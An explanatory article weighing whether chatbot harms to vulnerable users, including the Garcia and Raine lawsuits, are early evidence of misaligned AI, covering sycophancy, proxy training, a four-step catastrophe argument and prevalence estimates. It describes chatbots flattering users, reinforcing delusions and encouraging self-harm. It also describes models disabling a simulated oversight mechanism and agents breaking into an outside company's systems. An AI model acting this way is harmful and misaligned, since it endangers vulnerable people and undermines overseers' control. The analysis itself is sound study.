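# Chatbot harms to vulnerable users as evidence about misaligned AI

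## What is the disagreement about?

Since 2024, families and state governments in the United States have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that their chatbots encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and fostered dependence. Many of the people in these cases were vulnerable users, meaning people whom a given chatbot reply is unusually likely to harm because of age, illness, isolation or crisis. The disagreement is about whether such harms are an early sign that AI could one day turn catastrophically against people, or the result of companies selling unsafe products.

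On the *precursor reading*, the harms are an early, small case of the failure that could make advanced AI catastrophic. Developers trained a system on a measurable proxy for what people want, and it ended up acting against some users' interests. If a far more capable system had the same fault, people might be unable to correct it.

On the *consumer-safety reading*, companies released products that were dangerous to some customers, and the remedies are the usual ones for dangerous products, such as better testing, design changes, age limits and liability. On this view, the harms are very weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

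People who hold the precursor reading can agree that the companies were careless, and people who hold the consumer-safety reading can agree that training produced the behavior. The two sides disagree about what one can infer from the harms about systems that do not yet exist.

### Companions, assistants and confidants

A companion chatbot is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or fictional character. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) names Replika, Character.AI and XiaoIce as popular examples and describes them as using memory and personalization to build a long emotional connection. An assistant chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a general-purpose tool for writing, coding or looking things up.

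Users do not keep to that division. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, found that relationships with chatbots often began without the person looking for one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

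Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on the wording of the question. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) estimated that 27% of US adult internet users have emotional or social interactions with systems like ChatGPT, and that a third of those users considered the chatbot a friend. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that this measure is so broad that asking for a funny poem might count, and compares it with a Pew Research Center survey in which 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The figures are higher among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

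People mostly give ordinary reasons for talking to chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, in which enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons. A respondent quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) found it easier to raise worries about family and relationships with AI "without feeling judged." *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance, explains the appeal by three product features, none of which requires the program to feel anything: the chatbot answers at once, draws on earlier conversations, and presents a recognizable character.

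Confiding in a chatbot may be harmless for most people, but it seems to be how unhealthy dependency starts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents by type and counts 54 of unhealthy dependency. In 49 of those, reliance typically formed around what the user confided or asked advice about, and grew as the chatbot displaced people the user might otherwise have turned to.

### How a chatbot is made

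To build a chatbot, developers start with a neural network, a mathematical structure with a huge number of adjustable connections, and use a training procedure to set them. They do not write the chatbot's replies or a list of rules from which the replies follow.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For text, this process adjusts the network's connections so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing, such as a medical leaflet, a love letter, or a conspiracy theorist's manifesto. Developers filter the data, but little else in this stage makes the model favor the leaflet over the manifesto.

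Post-training turns the base model into something that people can use. OpenAI has described how it did this for ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The company first trained the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, repeatedly having the model respond to prompts, scoring the responses, and adjusting the model's connections to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the *reward signal*. OpenAI combined several, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written guidelines, and whether users liked it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shaped the model's behavior.

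Scores can come from paid raters who compare responses, from a second model trained to predict what raters would prefer, or from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Some tasks allow a better method. For example, a program can check the answer to a math problem. In a conversation with a lonely person, developers rely on whether somebody liked the reply at the time, because no program can check whether it was good for that person over the next six months.

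After training, a company has to choose which candidate version to release. OpenAI ran automated tests, had its own experts chat with the candidate, checked it for safety, and then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User approval can therefore shape a chatbot twice, first as a reward signal in training and again when the company picks a version to release. Even a developer that didn't train on user feedback could end up with a model that is good at pleasing users, if it released the version they liked best.

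It is hard to know how well this account fits other companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have limited information about how developers build most advanced models.

### Proxies, sycophancy and misalignment

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they want. Suppose a call center manager wants customers' problems solved. That is hard to measure, so the manager tracks the average length of a call. This is a fair guide at first, since a quick call usually means a quick solution. Once their pay depends on the average, staff find that the surest way to improve it is to get rid of callers with difficult problems. The average keeps improving, while the customers in the worst trouble get no help. *Proxy optimization* means pushing a proxy so hard that it improves while the thing it stands for gets worse.

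*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a well-known example from machine learning, in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw ended up between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp to the human judges and earned the reward. In an experiment closer to chatbots, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often.

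For a chatbot, the obvious proxies are approval and *engagement*, meaning measured use of the product, such as session length, messages sent or the days on which a user returns. Both usually go along with being useful, but not always.

One way a model can win approval without being useful is through *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that the line between sycophancy and ordinary personalization is unclear. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that agreeing with people often scores better than disagreeing, so training on approval tends to make models agreeable. It adds that ordinary measures of helpfulness miss the problem because an agreeable answer looks helpful.

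The rate of sycophancy varies by subject. The programmer Willison quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, which used an automatic classifier to detect signs such as disproportionate praise for an idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The average is therefore much lower than the rate for some subjects, and the gap may be largest where users have the least to check an answer against.

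Over a long exchange, sycophancy can turn into *delusion reinforcement*, in which the chatbot affirms and elaborates on a user's false beliefs. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who examined 17 reported cases with colleagues, described the effect to Scientific American as "a sort of echo chamber for one" (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*).

The last term, *misalignment*, means that a model reliably acts toward ends its developers did not intend. It describes a pattern of behavior and does not imply consciousness or malice. Misalignment can arise because the reward was a poor proxy, as with the claw, or because the model learned the wrong lesson from a good reward. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

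Whether these cases are "examples of misalignment" depends largely on whose intentions the writer's definition counts. If only the developer's count, a chatbot that keeps people talking because the company wanted it to is not misaligned, and the fault is the company's. But if the company wanted honest help and got flattery, the model is misaligned. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users attributed sycophancy to technical causes, with some calling it a byproduct of training, while many thought it was a deliberate decision to keep customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition that also counts conflict with the intentions of users or society. By that definition, a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions could be misaligned whatever the company intended.

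### The catastrophe argument in four steps

The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic has many versions. The one that matters for the chatbot cases is as follows, and Ngo and colleagues give an academic statement of most of it.

1. **Training rewards a proxy.** Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as human approval. Where approval and the real aim differ, training favors approval.
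2. **The model acquires tendencies that differ from what its developers intended.** Training leaves behind lasting dispositions, which carry over into situations that the developers never tested.
3. **Developers cannot reliably find or remove these tendencies.** Nobody can yet read a model's aims off its connections, so developers judge by behavior. Penalizing the bad behavior they catch may remove it, or may only leave the kinds that they do not catch. The difficulty grows if a model can recognize when it is under test.
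4. **A far more capable system pursues those tendencies strategically and resists correction.** Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for nearly any goal, so a system that plans well enough could do both, whatever its particular goal happened to be.

The argument needs all four steps. A chatbot that flatters a distressed person might illustrate the first three, if the facts bear that out, but step 4 requires abilities that flattery does not involve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among these abilities concealing behavior from overseers, carrying out long plans without help, and evading attempts to regain control. It concludes that the systems of late 2025 lacked the required combination, a judgment that goes out of date quickly. The report discusses companion chatbots separately, in a section on risks to human autonomy. It also mentions an earlier chatbot that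 threatened its users, but says only that it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. The central disagreement is over how much more likely step 4 would be if steps 1 to 3 had already happened in a consumer product.

### Why these cases matter to the debate

Skeptics have long complained that the catastrophe argument isn't based on observation. The Cosmos Institute, in *Not Even Wrong*, contrasts today's estimates of the probability of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who in 1662 used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London would die before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known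 proponents of the argument. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about current AI systems, rather than for a demonstration of hostile superintelligence, and they say the book offers no such theory.

Ngo and colleagues partly answered this sort of complaint by arguing that waiting for clear evidence is a poor policy when the harm may be severe and new abilities can appear with little warning. That is a reason to think ahead, but the observations are still missing.

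The chatbot cases might be evidence about misaligned AI. Much of the other evidence comes from laboratory tests, some of them quite contrived. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it at all costs, and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The cases in the lawsuits concern products in ordinary use, and they are among the few harms from deployed AI with named victims. One victim was a 14-year-old boy who talked with a Character.AI companion for ten months and died by suicide in February 2024.

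Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the reports of delusion in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their point is that chatbots that can explain why one should not encourage a delusion keep encouraging delusions, even while their makers try to stop it. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that small harms today will grow into large ones. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behavior on the book's list of troubling incidents, which includes these delusions, is rare and recognizably human.

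A single well-documented event can support both readings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US regulatory agencies, says that the training error was to give more weight to users' immediate pleasure, and that the model exploited the score. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that account. But *Tech Brief* goes on to ask a regulator's questions about who approved the release, what the company knew about the risk beforehand, and which safety metrics it uses internally. Yudkowsky and Soares ask instead why the flattery was still there in August.

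## What has been alleged, and what have courts decided?

As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot maker liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). An app maker compiled that record from court dockets and the websites of attorneys general. The largest group of cases was still undecided in late November. Only one judge has ruled in detail on whether such a suit has a legal basis.

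That ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the allegations were true. In American lawsuits, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Only then might a jury decide what happened. A settlement can end the case at any point, with no finding either way.

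Discovery may be more useful than a verdict for judging whether these harms are an early case of misaligned AI, because internal records could show what a company rewarded in training and what it knew about the results. Complaints are a poor substitute for those records because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a few dozen lines from months of conversation can mislead.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

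Megan Garcia filed the first of the wrongful-death suits in federal court in Florida on October 22, 2024. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February.

Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations. Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and also with one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist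 who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

On February 23, 2024, Sewell's parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he would come home to her. When he asked what she would say if he could come home right then, the character urged him to. He died soon afterward.

That last exchange is hard to interpret. The quoted words do not mention death, and a fictional lover might well ask someone to come home. Garcia also alleged that characters had made remarks about suicide in earlier conversations, which would have been warning signs. The model may have encouraged a suicide, or it may have continued a role-play without recognizing what the user meant. Garcia's claims did not depend on which it did, since a company can be liable for either, but the difference matters a good deal for what we can learn about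 AI from the case.

Garcia also alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules. By her account, they had built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google and left after Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired both founders. If this account is right, people released a product after their employer had judged something similar unsafe, which can be explained without any theory of misaligned AI.

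### What Judge Conway decided

The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. On May 20, 2025, Conway declined to dismiss the case on either ground. She allowed Garcia to pursue claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, in part because any such conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother. Garcia agreed to drop Alphabet.

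Whether the app was a product mattered because Florida, like most states, holds sellers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. Courts generally refuse to extend this rule to ideas and words. Earlier courts had refused to treat *Dungeons & Dragons* materials, or a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, as defective products. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it.

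Garcia's complaint covered both content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and design choices. These choices were the lack of age checks, the absence of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms of the characters, which stuttered and appeared to type. Conway ruled that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the design defects, if Garcia could prove them, had made the harmful conversations possible.

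It is unclear how this distinction applies to a tendency a model learns in training. If training leaves a model inclined to go along with whatever a user says, that tendency results from how developers built the product, but it appears only in the model's words. Conway counted human mannerisms as part of the design, which suggests that a manner of speaking can be a defect. She did not have to decide whether a habit of agreeing with users can also be a defect. The answer matters for the consumer-safety reading because ordinary product law is a less useful remedy if it does not cover the fault.

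Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, as a beer seller in an earlier case could assert its customers' rights, but it still had to show that the output was speech. The defendants compared their characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech, but Conway found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of network on which these chatbots run.) She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage."

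*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis of the issue cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection is serious, and the settlement meant that no higher court would consider it in this case. Conway's doubt rested on the point that no human decides what the model will say, which people who hold the precursor reading also stress.

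Conway also found that Character Technologies could owe its users a duty of care, because it had released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control. Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and computing power, and that its employees had researched the dangers of the underlying model.

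### The other Character.AI suits

Other families also sued. In December 2024 two parents sued in federal court in Texas on behalf of their children. They alleged that characters had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual content and had suggested to a 17-year-old boy with autism that killing one's parents could be an understandable response to limits on screen time. In September 2025 Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado over the suicide of their 13-year-old daughter. They alleged that she had told a character about her plans and that the app did not get her any help. Another family sued in New York. No judge ruled on the merits of the Texas case, and none of these suits produced a decision like Conway's.

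On January 7, 2026, the parties told the Florida court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finish the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The deal went beyond Garcia's case and covered various injuries to underage users, including two teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Moen quotes a court filing that calls it a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants."

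A California probate court approved the settlement agreement in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on October 11. Garcia dismissed her case on October 15 and the Texas case ended on October 21, both *with prejudice*, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. The terms of the Florida settlement are not on the public docket. The defendants may have settled because they expected to lose, or because a trial over a child's death would have been costly and embarrassing even if they won.

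Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, the day after the referee's approval. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property, subject to better offers. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell substantially all its assets, free of existing claims as far as the law allows. The notice lists an auction on December 1 and a court hearing on December 3 and 4.

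Factors other than the lawsuits may have contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue, and dozens of employees later left for Google along with the founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Kentucky's attorney general had sued separately in January 2026, and the state later disclosed redacted parts of the complaint. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes several conversations from 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and recommended dangerous dieting. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm when a user was thinking about it. A user also complained to the company's help center that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill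 and urged them toward suicide. The state alleges that some of the users were children, but it does not give ages for these examples, and the circumstances are unclear. Oberoi tried to get similar replies from the app in October 2026 and could not.

These conversations took place after Garcia sued, when the company already knew that people blamed its product for a death. They also don't look like flattery. A chatbot that insults a distressed user may be playing a cruel character that another user created, or imitating abuse in its training data. Either could happen even if no one had trained it to please people.

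### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT, and it extended the litigation from companion chatbots to a general-purpose assistant.

According to the Raines' complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the fall of 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, offered to help him write a note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might have noticed. He died on April 11, 2025.

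The Raines also allege that a separate OpenAI program, which labels messages that may be harmful, flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, yet nothing stopped the conversations. If that is true, OpenAI could detect the problem but had not connected the detector to anything that would have helped. That would be a familiar kind of corporate failure, but it would not explain why the model gave such replies.

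In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said the full chat record showed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

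Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot could recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give the replies that the Raines quote. A hundred referrals would suggest that OpenAI's safety training had worked to some extent and that the model did not reliably steer Adam toward harm, but they would not excuse the other replies. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts is partly about causation, but it also implies that he was vulnerable before he used ChatGPT, and the Raines' case is largely that OpenAI should have designed it with vulnerable users in mind.

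He died two weeks before OpenAI released the unusually sycophantic update of April 25, 2025, so that update cannot explain his death. If training was at fault, the problem was already in an earlier version.

### The wider litigation against OpenAI

On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California. Four concerned the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks alleged that ChatGPT had caused or worsened their delusions.

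Their lawyers asked the courts to handle these cases together with Raine's, in a motion that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). All eight suits concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The lawyers allege that OpenAI fostered dependence through features including memory of intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, sycophancy and constant availability. In four of the death cases, they also allege that the company broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* warns that the motion is a partisan presentation. The motion describes people with very different histories in almost identical language and attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight, so it is more useful for understanding the lawyers' theory than for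 learning what happened to each person.

OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, and put 12 cases into a single proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but the cases remain separate, so a jury could still reach different conclusions about different people. Murphy also paused the cases, including any new disputes over discovery, until the court system assigned a judge to run the proceeding.

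The bank's case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly affirmed his paranoid beliefs, including the belief that she was plotting against him. In a related federal suit, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the case or put it on hold because of the state litigation. He refused in April 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he found that the cases did not overlap enough, partly because the alleged harms differed. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

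OpenAI can argue that a user broke its terms or ignored its warnings, but that argument is weaker against the family of Soelberg's mother, who wasn't the one talking to ChatGPT and never agreed to the terms. Of the cases in this litigation, hers also comes closest to showing a danger to the general public, though that danger is still far from the kind the catastrophe argument describes.

On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Tech Justice Law expected these suits to join the coordinated proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from late November, describes the families as still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

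### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, read the eight new complaints and found that they mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

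The families need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death or injury, while a state suing over deceptive claims generally has to show that the company misled consumers. The states might therefore win without anyone establishing whether ChatGPT caused a suicide, and such a win would provide little evidence about how the model behaves or why.

The states behind the eight suits share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the suits aren't eight independent investigations. OpenAI responded that it had built strong protections for different age groups and wanted to work with the states.

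The states also cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. So the same complaints cover a chatbot that flatters lonely people and software that commits computer crimes against its developer's wishes, roughly the two problems linked in the precursor reading. But the states include both because both undercut OpenAI's claims about safety. They do not have to show that the two problems have a common cause, and Bernard and Hendrix do not report any attempt by the states to do so.

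| Case | Court | Core allegation | Defense | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal, Florida | The app's design caused a 14-year-old's suicide | The output is protected speech and the app is not a product | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled and dismissed, October 2026 |
| Texas and Colorado families v. Character Technologies | Federal | Characters harmed children, one of whom died by suicide | Settled before any court tested one | Dismissed, October 2026 |
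| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | State, Kentucky | Chatbots encouraged self-harm | No ruling on any defense | Unresolved when the company entered bankruptcy |
| Raine v. OpenAI | State, San Francisco | ChatGPT assisted a 16-year-old's suicide | Misuse; earlier suicidal thoughts; more than 100 referrals to help | In the coordinated proceeding |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | State, California | GPT-4o's design led to four suicides and three cases of delusion | Plaintiffs expect the same defenses as in Raine | In the coordinated proceeding |
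| Soelberg cases | State and federal, California | ChatGPT affirmed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | The federal suit should give way to the state cases | Both undecided; the federal suit may proceed |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Nine state courts | OpenAI misled the public about safety | The company has built protections for young users | No rulings as of late October 2026 |

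### What kinds of harm the plaintiffs allege

The allegations fall into several kinds, and they do not all point to the same fault.

Self-harm is the most serious alleged harm and the most common in the death cases. Plaintiffs often claim both that a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm and that it failed to intervene. The final messages in Garcia's case look more like a failure to intervene, while the Raines and the state of Kentucky allege encouragement. Fixing a failure to intervene might require only a better detector or a rule that ends the conversation. Encouragement is more worrying evidence about training if the plaintiffs can show that the model did it regularly, not just once in thousands of messages.

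Delusion reinforcement is the alleged harm that most closely fits sycophancy. Plaintiffs in the Soelberg, Madden, Irwin and Brooks cases allege that ChatGPT agreed with false beliefs and built on them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar suit from July 2026, by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and then encouraged him to attempt suicide. If training on approval can harm vulnerable users, one would most expect to see that harm in these cases, because a person with a delusion usually wants others to believe it.

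Nearly all the families allege isolation and dependence. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." The June 2026 suit reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* blames ChatGPT's design for a daughter's death. Dependence is hard to assess from a complaint, because someone already withdrawing from friends may turn to a chatbot for that reason. The lawyers tend to argue that the companies designed their products to create it. If they are right, the dependence was not misalignment under the definition that considers only the developer's intentions.

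Sexual content with minors is prominent in the Character.AI cases, but it is probably the least informative about misaligned AI. A role-play app with romantic characters will produce romantic and sexual conversations, and if it does not check ages, some of them will be with children. Conway listed the missing age checks and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content among the alleged design defects. A company could fix both without understanding anything about the model's aims.

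The last kind is dangerous medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. The model might have been sycophantic, going along with what she wanted, or it might have been wrong about the medicine, as a careless reference book could be. Telling which would require the whole conversation and, ideally, a test of whether the model gives the same advice to someone who hopes to stay on the drug.

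## How common are these harms, and do chatbots cause them?

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common these harms are, because they include only people who found a lawyer or whose families did. The largest counts come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses that total to convert two of the three shares into numbers of people. The third can be converted the same way.

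| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, counting implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people showed more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer total of 900 million weekly users. At the same rates, about 630,000 of them would have possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, and the rates may well have changed since.

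The counts are also less reliable than they look, because even small error rates can badly distort the count of a rare condition. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users is psychotic or manic, and that OpenAI's detector catches nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 2,000 other users. Out of a million users, it would flag 90 people correctly and 500 by mistake. The total, 0.059%, is close to OpenAI's figure, but about 85% of those flagged would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The detector will also miss people who never tell ChatGPT what they are going through.

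Even an exact count of these harms would not show whether chatbots caused them. Between 1.5% and 3.5% of people meet the criteria for a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, so a product used by 800 million people will have millions of these people as users even if it causes no psychosis. People in crisis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, and for some extra ones, such as being awake and alone late at night. To learn whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it. It would also help to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation, but did not report the rate itself.

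### What counts as "AI psychosis"

The press calls the most striking cases "AI psychosis," a term many researchers avoid. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disordered thinking, but most of the reported cases involve only delusions, so *An Echo Chamber of One* mentions "AI-associated delusions" as an alternative. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, use "AI delusions" because it describes a symptom rather than a diagnosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, treats "AI psychosis" as a description of timing, meaning that symptoms began or got worse while someone was using a chatbot.

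Estimates of how common AI psychosis is can vary tenfold depending on the definition, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander found in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He points out that psychiatrists don't usually diagnose a delusion when many people share the belief, however strange it is. So a thousand people who pick up one conspiracy theory from social media would not be considered psychotic, but if a chatbot leads a thousand people to a thousand different theories, each may look ill because nobody else shares the belief.

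### Attempts to measure how often it happens

Alexander surveyed readers of his blog without telling them the subject in advance, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. He got 4,156 responses. The main question was whether the respondent or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He assumed that this covered 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 in all. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

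This method sounds unreliable, so Alexander tested it on two questions with known answers. The survey implied that 0.3% of people have an identical twin and that 1.2% are called Michael, close to the true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. The check supports the arithmetic, but people who know a friend's name may not know about his delusional conversations with ChatGPT.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 involved other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, someone with no known risk factors had picked up odd ideas but was otherwise mostly normal. Only six people, a tenth of the cases, had apparently gone from no known risk factors to full psychosis. Alexander used that fraction to reach his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year, which he offers only as an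 order of magnitude. The estimate depends on six secondhand accounts by people who were mostly not doctors and who had already decided that AI was involved.

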